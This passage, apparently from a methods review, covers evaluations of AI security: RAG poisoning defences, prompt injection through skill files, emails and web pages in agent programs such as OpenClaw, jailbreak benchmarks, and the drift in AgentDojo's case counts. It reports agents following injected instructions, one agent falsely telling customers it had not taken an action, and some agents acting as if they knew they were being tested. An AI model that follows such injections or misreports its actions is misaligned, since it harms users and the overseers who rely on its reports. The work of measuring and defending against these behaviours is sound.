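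A tester can check whether the uncertain labels could change the ranking by resolving all of them against the winner. If every uncertain TrustRAG answer on HotpotQA were counted as a successful attack, its total would rise from 11 to 21, still well below the 35 definite successes with no defence. On NQ, its total would rise from 7 to 18, compared with 20 for KeywordAgg, a margin that a few wrong definite labels could reverse. When Dahal and Xiong compared only the 77 NQ questions with definite labels for both defences, TrustRAG's attack success rate was 14.3 percentage points lower than KeywordAgg's, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 24.3. The HotpotQA result is therefore solid, while TrustRAG's advantage over KeywordAgg on NQ is likely but less certain.

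The model judge was much less useful for measuring utility. It agreed with people on only 50 of 68 definite labels for whether an answer was correct. On a separate set of 200 clean HotpotQA questions, it was uncertain about 147 of TrustRAG's answers, which tended to be long explanations. TrustRAG clearly made the model endorse fewer false answers, but these tests don't show how often it still gave the employee a usable answer.

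Tests of poisoning defences also rarely show how often the assistant refuses to answer. None of the papers reviewed in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports the share of questions refused, though some report accuracy as well as ASR, which reveals refusals indirectly.

Even a good judge can miscount successful attacks if the harness gives it the wrong text. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's adapter saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final answers. String matching then found 23 successful attacks on HotpotQA with one planted passage, which would have made KeywordAgg seem far better than the other defences. After Dahal and Xiong recovered the full answers, the count was 60, the same as with no defence.

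## The same model in different agent programs

Tables of security results usually have one row per model, but in agent tests each row describes a model running in a particular agent program, the software that supplies its prompts and tools and runs it in a loop. A company might choose a model for its staff assistant because only 5% of attacks on it succeeded in a test. If the test's agent program paused for approval before every email but the company's assistant sends email immediately, the 5% is poor evidence about the assistant, even if the attacks are the same and every result was judged correctly.

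### Prompts, sources, steps and checks

An agent program supplies much of the text a model reads, and the wording can greatly affect the model's answers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) changed the instructions for an internal review step while keeping the number of model calls the same. Six models answered 300 questions from a test of social bias. When the instructions most strongly urged the models to look for bias, accuracy fell for all six, by 2.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models became more likely to say that a passage didn't settle the question when it did. These tests involved no attacks, but the wording of a system prompt could similarly make an agent more or less likely to act on an injected request.

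The program also affects how much the model trusts each source. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, the agent treats skill files, which describe how to do particular jobs, as operating procedures. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks planted in skill files, emails and web pages. For all five models tested in OpenClaw, attacks in skill files succeeded most often and those in web pages least often. Trust may not explain the whole gap, because the study used attacks written and refined separately for each route.

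The order and number of steps matter because an agent can follow an injection only if it reads it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* tested this with 20 tasks and GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. The same agent program ran every task, with the injection in a different tool result each time:

| Position of the injection | Runs that reached it | Runs that followed it | ASR |
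|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the fall in ASR came from runs that ended before the agent reached the injection. The agent also seemed less likely to follow an injection that it met later, but only seven runs reached the second position and seven reached the third. An agent program that opens the inbox first would put an injected email in the most dangerous position.

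Changing the step limit made almost no difference. With limits of three, five and seven steps, the ASR for an injection in the first tool result was 60%, 60% and 65%, and the rates for the second and third positions did not change. Every task needed only three tool calls, which even the lowest limit allowed, so these results don't show how a limit would affect longer tasks.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero at every injection position. With the injection in the first tool result, it answered without using any tool in 9 of the 20 runs. The paper predicts that the model's ASR would rise towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% in a program that forced it to use tools. But the model never followed the injection in the 11 runs where it used a tool, which is evidence against that prediction.

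Finally, a program can check an action before the agent takes it. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), which calls the agent program a "harness", tested this in a simulated bank whose manual sets rules for refunds, loan withdrawals and suspicious transfers. The customers were ordinary or impatient people, not attackers, so the study measures compliance with rules rather than resistance to attacks. In one program, a second call to the same model reviewed each action and message before it took effect. Rule violations fell from 9.6% of cases to 6.4%, and wrongful refusals did not increase, but the program used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. The review did not improve compliance with a rule that depended on counting days, presumably because the reviewer made the same mistakes as the agent. The reviewer might also fail to stop an injection if it reads the same planted text.

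### One model in three programs

Wei and colleagues also tested whether changing the whole program affects how often attacks succeed. Their benchmark has 120 cases, eight for each combination of three attack routes and five kinds of work, such as finance and law. Each case is a conversation of up to 64 turns, and the planted text appears after more than 40 turns. An attack succeeds only if the agent completes the harmful action, for example by putting the attacker's values into an email draft.

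Claude Sonnet 4.6 was run in OpenClaw and two other agent programs. Nanobot is a lightweight program with similar tools, and NemoClaw is NVIDIA's version of OpenClaw that restricts network and file access.

| Agent program | Skill files | Email | Web pages | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |

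Skill files were the most successful attack route in OpenClaw, while email was the most successful in Nanobot. A company with a limited budget for defences might therefore protect different sources depending on which program it tested.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. Wei and colleagues describe 40 cases per route and take the majority result of three runs, but 33.3% isn't a possible score for 40 cases. All the Nanobot and NemoClaw percentages fit 24 cases per route, so the tests in those programs may have used fewer cases. If so, skill files had 22 successes to email's 18 in OpenClaw, and 12 to email's 15 in Nanobot. The overall difference of 8.6 percentage points would have a 95% interval from about −6 to 23, treating the two sets as separate samples.

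Each program also came with its own default prompt and tools, so the comparison can't show which feature caused any difference. NemoClaw's restrictions did not give it a lower ASR than OpenClaw. One likely reason is that a network rule can't stop an agent from writing a secret into a draft, which already counts as a successful attack.

The choice of model made a larger difference than the choice of program. In OpenClaw, overall ASR ranged from 40.0% for Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1. But only Sonnet was tested in the other two programs, so we can't tell whether the models would rank the same way there.

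### Small averages and changed rankings

Wei and colleagues present their comparison as an extension of Gringras's main experiment, which covered question answering rather than attacks. In that experiment, six models answered questions directly and then in three agent programs. The questions tested for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Across 60,112 answers, the program explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Two of the programs lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points each. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model separately and combines the answers.

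These averages hide large effects in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaged over the models, the change was only 0.4 points.

Some of the loss under map-reduce was an artefact of the test. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the calls that handled the parts did not include them. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

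Huyut found a similar contrast between averages and individual models in the simulated bank. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in five agent programs. The average share of cases the models handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across the programs. The table shows results for three of the programs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Manual in the prompt | Manual available only by search | Manual in the prompt, plus reviewer |
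|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 84.6% (78–89) | 89.7% (84–94) | 92.9% (88–96) |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 88.5% (82–93) | 87.8% (82–92) | 89.7% (84–94) |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 89.7% (84–94) | 82.1% (75–87) | 93.6% (89–96) |
| Gemma-4-31b | 92.3% (87–96) | 89.7% (84–94) | 92.3% (87–96) |

Qwen ranked first with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. The number of cases it handled correctly fell from 146 to 128, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its rank is much less certain, because only six cases separated first place from last with the reviewer. A test of whether the program's effect depended on the model gave *p* = 0.07, which Huyut calls suggestive rather than conclusive at this sample size. Huyut treats the changes in rank as a warning against testing in a single program rather than as a precise ordering.

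The program also affected how visible the violations were. In 26.1% of violations, two model judges agreed that the agent had told the customer it had not taken an action it had just taken. The share was 41.3% in a program where the model wrote its actions and its reply together. A judge that read only the replies would therefore have overrated that program more than the others.

Evidence from coding agents is mixed. Huyut cites a benchmark in which three agent programs had nearly identical rates of harmful violations. But *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, July 2026) reported that switching only the agent program reversed outcomes in both directions.

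### A standard program or each model's own

Testers can compare models by running them all in one standard program or by running each in the program its developer supplies. The choice can reverse the models' ranking. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested three models both ways and scored how well each kept within its permissions for tools, files and information, with 1 meaning no violations.

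| Model | OpenClaw | Developer's own program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.34 (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.43 (Claude Code) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.53 (Claude Code) |

GPT-5.4 scored highest of the three models in OpenClaw but lowest when each model ran in its developer's own program. Liu and colleagues attribute its lower score in Codex to the much larger number of actions it took there, which also raised its task completion from 0.66 to 0.76. The scores come from ordinary requests, so they don't show that GPT-5.4 is easier to attack in Codex. On a separate measure of stability under indirect prompt injection, all three models did slightly better in their developers' programs, and GPT-5.4 rose from 0.18 to 0.24.

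Using a standard program rules out differences between programs as an explanation for a difference between models. If two models have the same prompts, tools and step limit, a difference in ASR that exceeds the noise must come from the models or from how well each suits that program. This kind of comparison can help a company choose a model for its own agent program. The right standard is then the company's own program, since a ranking from OpenClaw might not hold there.

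Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept a fixed program as a valid basis for comparing models, but note that its design may suit some models better than others. The choice of program can greatly affect measured capability. In results they cite from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard program and 55.4% in Claude Code. A standard program can also leave out a security check that a developer built for its own model.

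Testing each model in its developer's program shows buyers which product is safer as sold. Buyers get the program's prompts, permissions and approval steps along with the model, so a test without them would measure a product that nobody sells. But testing the whole product can't show how much of a good result is due to the model, and the result may not hold if the buyer later moves the model into another program.

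Testing several models in each of several agent programs can separate the model's effect on the score from the program's. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did this with three models and three programs on 100 coding tasks. Changing the program moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 percentage points, while changing the model within a program moved it by 2.5 to 5.0. They deliberately chose models with similar scores on a public leaderboard, so this doesn't show that programs generally matter more than models. Wei and colleagues tested five models in OpenClaw, and the scores differed by 35 points.

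The smallest useful comparison tests two models in two agent programs, with the same tasks and scoring. If the company is choosing between two models and may later replace its agent program, it could run the same attacks on all four combinations. This takes twice as many runs as comparing the models in one program, but it can show whether the model that is safer in the current program is also safer in the new one.

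## What a shared harness makes comparable

A company that tests two models in its own assistant can give both the same tasks and scoring. It has less control when it chooses between two published defences, because each defence's inventors probably used their own models, attacks and judge. Results from separate papers differ partly because their setups differ. A shared harness can hold the setup fixed while testers swap the attack or the defence, so any remaining difference in results should come from the swap.

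Readers often can't rebuild a paper's setup to check its results. When De Stefano and colleagues looked for attacks to include in Rag 'n Roll, they found 11 papers on manipulating retrieval or ranking, but only three supplied the code or other material needed to run the methods. *Indirect Prompt Injections* compares its Sanitizer with other defences on AgentDojo. It marks CaMeL, PromptArmor and two versions of MELON as non-replicable and uses their published figures, because the researchers could not fully reproduce those results.

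### Whether a fixed setup is a fair one

A harness can hold the setup fixed only for methods that fit its interface, and most methods need an adapter. Dahal and Xiong adapted TrustRAG and KeywordAgg so that both defences received the same saved passages, called the model in the same way and were scored in the same way. They built these adapters for Llama models, so when they repeated their experiments with Mistral 7B, they tested only the detectors, which examine the retrieved passages before the model answers. TrustRAG's advantage over KeywordAgg might not hold with Mistral. Dahal and Xiong also state that they adapted components of the original systems rather than reproducing them exactly, so a poor score could reflect the adapter instead of the defence.

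Giving every method the same settings can favour some of them. ABJAttack, a jailbreak, uses a helper model to write part of its prompt. Hong and colleagues ran it on 100 requests with four different helpers, keeping the target (Qwen3-8B) and the judge the same:

| Helper model | Helper refused | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 27% |

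PromptSecurity normally uses GPT-4o-mini as the helper for every attack that needs one. ABJAttack scores 17 percentage points lower with this helper than with Vicuna, while attacks that need no helper are unaffected. Letting each method use its inventors' preferred settings would avoid this disadvantage, but the setup would no longer be the same for every attack. A tester can report both results if the budget allows.

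A tester who suspects a fixed setting has caused a result can change that setting and rerun the test. In the main tests by Dahal and Xiong, the embedding model read up to 128 tokens (word fragments) of each genuine passage but up to 512 of each planted one. Because this difference could have affected the retrieval scores that the detectors rely on, Dahal and Xiong repeated the tests with a limit of 512 for both, and again with a different similarity measure. The detectors still failed when all five retrieved passages came from the attacker, so the unequal limits had not caused the failure.

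A difference between two defences in one harness therefore applies only to the adapted versions under the chosen settings. This conclusion is limited, but comparing results from separate papers rarely supports even that. A shared comparison also omits some methods. Hong and colleagues gave priority to attacks and defences with public code, so the best defence in their results is only the best of those they could run.

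### What sharing saves

A shared harness also saves work. Development of the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark*, a test of hacking skills, began before the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, and the benchmark has its own harness. That harness had to reset the test machines between runs, turn the model's text into commands, recognise success or failure and keep logs. Most agent tests need these functions, and developers can now get them from Inspect. For example, Inspect Evals' *AgentThreatBench*, which tests agents for threats such as memory poisoning and data theft, consists of tasks that run in Inspect.

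Governments have extended AgentDojo in the same way. CAISI reports that its staff spent several days improving the framework. They fixed bugs, connected it to Inspect and made it run cases concurrently. They also added attack goals for three risks that the original did not cover: running a program from an untrusted address, stealing large amounts of data and sending personalised phishing emails. For the first, they gave the agent command-line access to an isolated Linux machine. Building a comparable set of simulated workplaces from scratch would presumably have taken far longer.

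When one group improves a shared harness, other users can benefit too. The original AgentDojo now includes the new data-theft goals from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and most of the institute's bug fixes, so researchers elsewhere can get them by updating the software. If every group had its own harness, each would have to find and fix its own bugs.

Ports can also lose features. The original package of Debenedetti and colleagues' test suite lets a tester choose the model, defence and attack in a single command. The Inspect port leaves out the sample defences and lists only one built-in attack, a message presented as important instructions. A tester who wants to compare defences in Inspect first has to add them to a custom agent.

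### Shared errors and defences tuned to one test

The main objection to a shared harness is that one error can affect every paper that uses it. Suppose nine research groups each have their own harness, and each harness misstates ASR by its own random error, typically 5 percentage points. The average of their results would typically be off by 5/√9, or about 1.7 points. If all nine groups used the same harness, the average would still typically be off by about 5 points, and their agreement would make the wrong figure look well established.

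A harness's errors might cancel when a tester uses it to compare two defences, but only if they affect both equally. The faults in AgentDojo's tasks and scoring favoured one defence, the Sanitizer, and repairing them removed nearly all of its lead in utility under attack.

Developers may also tune their defences to a popular test, since they can see its cases and adjust a prompt or threshold until the score improves. *Indirect Prompt Injections* criticises PromptArmor for using different system messages for different benchmarks. A company that installs PromptArmor has to choose or write a message for its own assistant, and the published scores don't measure how well that message will work.

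One reply from supporters of shared harnesses is that maintainers can repair known faults and publish a new version. *Indirect Prompt Injections* releases corrected versions of AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench with new baseline results, and advises against relying on results from InjecAgent or the original Agent Security Bench in future work. Such repairs help only if later papers use the new version and rerun the older defences on it.

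Singapore AISI (2026) describes a joint exercise in which the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested three agents on the same scenarios, but each institute wrote its own test harness. None of the agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely. Agents often finished the task but opened information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong people. A review of the runs also found problems with the tests: simulated users sometimes swapped roles with the agent, some agents behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation, and automated judges misinterpreted some cases.

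Agreement between two such pipelines is stronger evidence than a second run of one pipeline, because a coding error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. However, both institutes used simulated users and LLM judges, so their pipelines could share the weaknesses of that approach. If the results disagree, the testers have to work out which pipeline is at fault.

Keeping test cases private makes it harder for developers to tune models to them. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has more than 24,000 prompts per language in its general safety test and keeps some of them private for official results. It also withholds the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark, partly to prevent such tuning and partly to avoid helping attackers. Most outsiders therefore can't check the hidden cases for faults, although MLCommons keeps the evidence for review by authorised auditors and trusted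 researchers. The US and UK institutes likewise did not publish the new attacks they wrote for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so anyone who runs the Inspect port gets only the older, weaker attack.

A test can also stay useful if its maintainers keep adding new cases, and public contests are a good source of them. In the contest with over 400 participants, CAISI found that attacks that worked on the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. Maintainers should therefore collect new attacks from contests against the most resistant models, because attacks that work only on less resistant models would soon give every new model a score near zero.

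### How AgentDojo grew from 629 cases to 949

When a benchmark is repaired or gains new cases, results from different versions may not be comparable. Two papers use the name AgentDojo for a benchmark of different sizes: it had 629 security cases in the 2024 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, while *Indirect Prompt Injections* gives its size as 949.

The framework pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment, so each new goal adds one case for every user task there. The table therefore multiplies user tasks by attacker's goals. Its middle column assumes that only the workspace suite changed, which gives a total of exactly 949.

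| Environment | 2024 paper | Later evaluations | Inspect port, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 × 6 = 240 | 40 × 14 = 560 | 42 × 15 = 630 |
| Slack | 21 × 5 = 105 | 21 × 5 = 105 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Travel | 20 × 7 = 140 | 20 × 7 = 140 | 20 × 7 = 140 |
| Banking | 16 × 9 = 144 | 16 × 9 = 144 | 16 × 9 = 144 |
| Total | 629 | 949 | 1,014 |

Eight new goals in the workspace account for all 320 extra cases. These goals almost certainly came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which added data-theft goals to that environment that were then merged into the original. The port's default settings also include two user tasks and one attacker's goal that need a command line. If the port pairs every task with every goal, a tester who switches these off, perhaps because the required software isn't installed, would have 944 cases instead of 1,014.

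The new mix of cases can change ASR even if the agent stays the same. Suppose attacks on an agent succeed in 20% of workspace cases, old or new, and 60% of all others. Its ASR would fall from 44.7% on the 629 cases to 36.4% on the 949, because workspace cases rise from 38% to 59% of the total. Someone who compared the two figures might credit the drop to a better defence.

Drift may also explain much of the gap between AgentDojo's original results and those from the Inspect port. GPT-4o's original ASR of 47.69% equals 300 successes in 629 cases. If the same 300 attacks had succeeded again and all 320 new cases had failed, ASR would have been 300/949, or 31.6%, close to the 31.4% measured with the port.

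The new cases probably did not all fail, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original 7.31% equals 46 successes, and its 8.5% in the port equals about 80. Unless the old cases succeeded more often in the port, about one in ten of the new ones succeeded against Claude. The new cases may therefore not explain the whole drop for GPT-4o. Only results for each case could show how much Inspect's agent loop contributed.

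Results from two versions can even appear in the same table. *Indirect Prompt Injections* gives 949 cases as the size of its own evaluation, but in its comparison of defences, the utility-under-attack figures for seven rivals all convert to whole numbers of cases out of 629. Six of the seven can't be whole numbers out of 949, so those rows seem to report results on the 2024 cases. The Sanitizer scored 69.15% and PromptArmor 68.68%, a difference too small to rank them even if both had been tested on the same cases.

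Reporting the right version number would prevent some of this confusion. One release of the AgentDojo package is numbered 0.1.15, the tasks in the Inspect port are version 1.2.1, and the port itself became version 2-A in February 2026. The port doesn't support earlier versions of the tasks. A tester can limit a run to selected user tasks and attacker's goals, but this would not restore the original wording of tasks that have changed.

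### The record a comparison needs

Results are easier to compare if testers publish a record of each run along with the average. PromptSecurity's log includes the prompts, responses, judge decisions, component settings, sample identifiers, query counts, calls to helper models, running times and dates. Hong and colleagues published 166,200 such records from their tests with harmful requests. Other researchers can use them to rescore the same responses with a new judge or compare two defences on matching requests.

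For an LLM application such as the staff assistant, the record also has to show what happened between the question and the answer. A sufficient record would contain:

- the versions of the framework, the tasks and every adapter, including the exact revision of any code taken from elsewhere, as Dahal and Xiong give for TrustRAG
- an identifier for each case, so that a reader can pick out the cases that two tests have in common
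- the full configuration, including the attacker's helper model and query budget
- the passages retrieved, the tool calls and the state of the environment before and after the run
- the judge's settings and the exact text it received
- every run that crashed, timed out or received no verdict
- the date of each run

Omitting even a minor entry from this record can hide a large effect. Hong and colleagues had one judge score the same saved ABJAttack responses twice. It marked 3% to 18% of them as harmful when given the original harmful request, and 83% to 94% when given the attack's rewritten prompt. A reader could not explain the difference from a record that gave only the judge's name.

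The record also needs a baseline without an attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, show how to build this into the design. They selected 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, and sent them to eight open-weight models. They then rewrote the same requests with known jailbreaks and sent them again, using the same scoring rules. The difference is the resilience gap:

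resilience gap = safe-response rate without attack − safe-response rate under attack

The average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. Without the baseline, a reader might attribute the whole 18.65% to the attacks.

The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. If the overall average weights all eight models equally, the five larger ones had a mean gap of about −0.5 points. Maple and colleagues suggest that a negative gap may occur because the model recognises the jailbreak's style and refuses, because it doesn't understand the rewritten request, or because the judge is wrong. Hong and colleagues found clear cases of misunderstanding. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of direct requests but only 24.8%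 on average across 16 attacks, partly because it couldn't decode some of the rewritten prompts. An unpaired test would have shown only the 24.8%, which could be mistaken for moderate resistance.

Pairing also removes some of the judge's error. If the judge has the same true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) in both conditions, its false positives largely cancel:

reported gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

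If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, true unsafe rates of 5% and 15% would appear as 9.25% and 17.75%. Both measured rates are too high, but the gap of 8.5 points between them is close to the true gap of 10. Correcting for the judge's errors fails if the attack changes how often the judge is wrong. Maple and colleagues excluded one of their 12 attacks from the results because their automated judges couldn't evaluate it properly.

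The MLCommons benchmark covers single text exchanges, not agents, but its design also works for LLM applications. Someone testing the staff assistant could add the defence as a second comparison, as Dahal and Xiong did with their four answers to each question.

### Results on hosted models

Even a complete record can't make a test on a hosted model exactly repeatable, because the provider may change the model, its safety filters or how it runs without changing the model's name. A report of the result therefore needs to include the test date.

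Suppose one group tests a filter in March and gets an ASR of 12%, and another tests a different filter in September and gets 6%. Both use the same harness and a hosted model with the same name. The second filter may be better, or the provider may have made the model more resistant between the tests. If both groups also ran the model without a filter, and the ASR fell from 30% in March to 15% in September, that would suggest the filters are about equally effective, since each would have stopped 60% of the attacks that otherwise succeed.

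Dated model names help show whether two tests used the same model. The original AgentDojo result for GPT-4o is from June 2024 and the Inspect result is from June 2025, but both are reported for the May 2024 version. A change in the model therefore probably doesn't explain the lower ASR, though the tester has to trust that the provider kept that version unchanged. Once the provider withdraws that version, nobody can repeat either test.

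### Options against comparability

Each new option makes a framework useful to more testers but also gives them another way to configure it differently. If two testers have an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each setting, their configurations will match 33% of the time with five settings but only 11% with ten. Testers often keep the defaults, which makes a match more likely, but the defaults may not resemble the application the testers want to protect.

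Some choices that make results hard to compare aren't labelled as settings. If a task's instructions don't mention web search, for example, one tester might let the agent search while another forbids it. CAISI recommends that benchmark designers standardise what agents may do in each benchmark, to make results more comparable and cheating easier to detect.

MLCommons fixes the requests, attacks and scoring to make results comparable, so a company can't use the official test to examine a retriever or a tool policy. Debenedetti and colleagues favour flexibility, and AgentDojo has drifted partly because people use it as intended.

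A framework can support both comparison and customisation if its developers publish one fixed configuration alongside the configurable options. A company choosing a defence for its assistant could test the defence in the fixed configuration, to compare it with other published defences, and then with the company's own retriever, documents and permissions. If the defence did well only in the fixed configuration, the company would know that the published ranking doesn't apply to its assistant.
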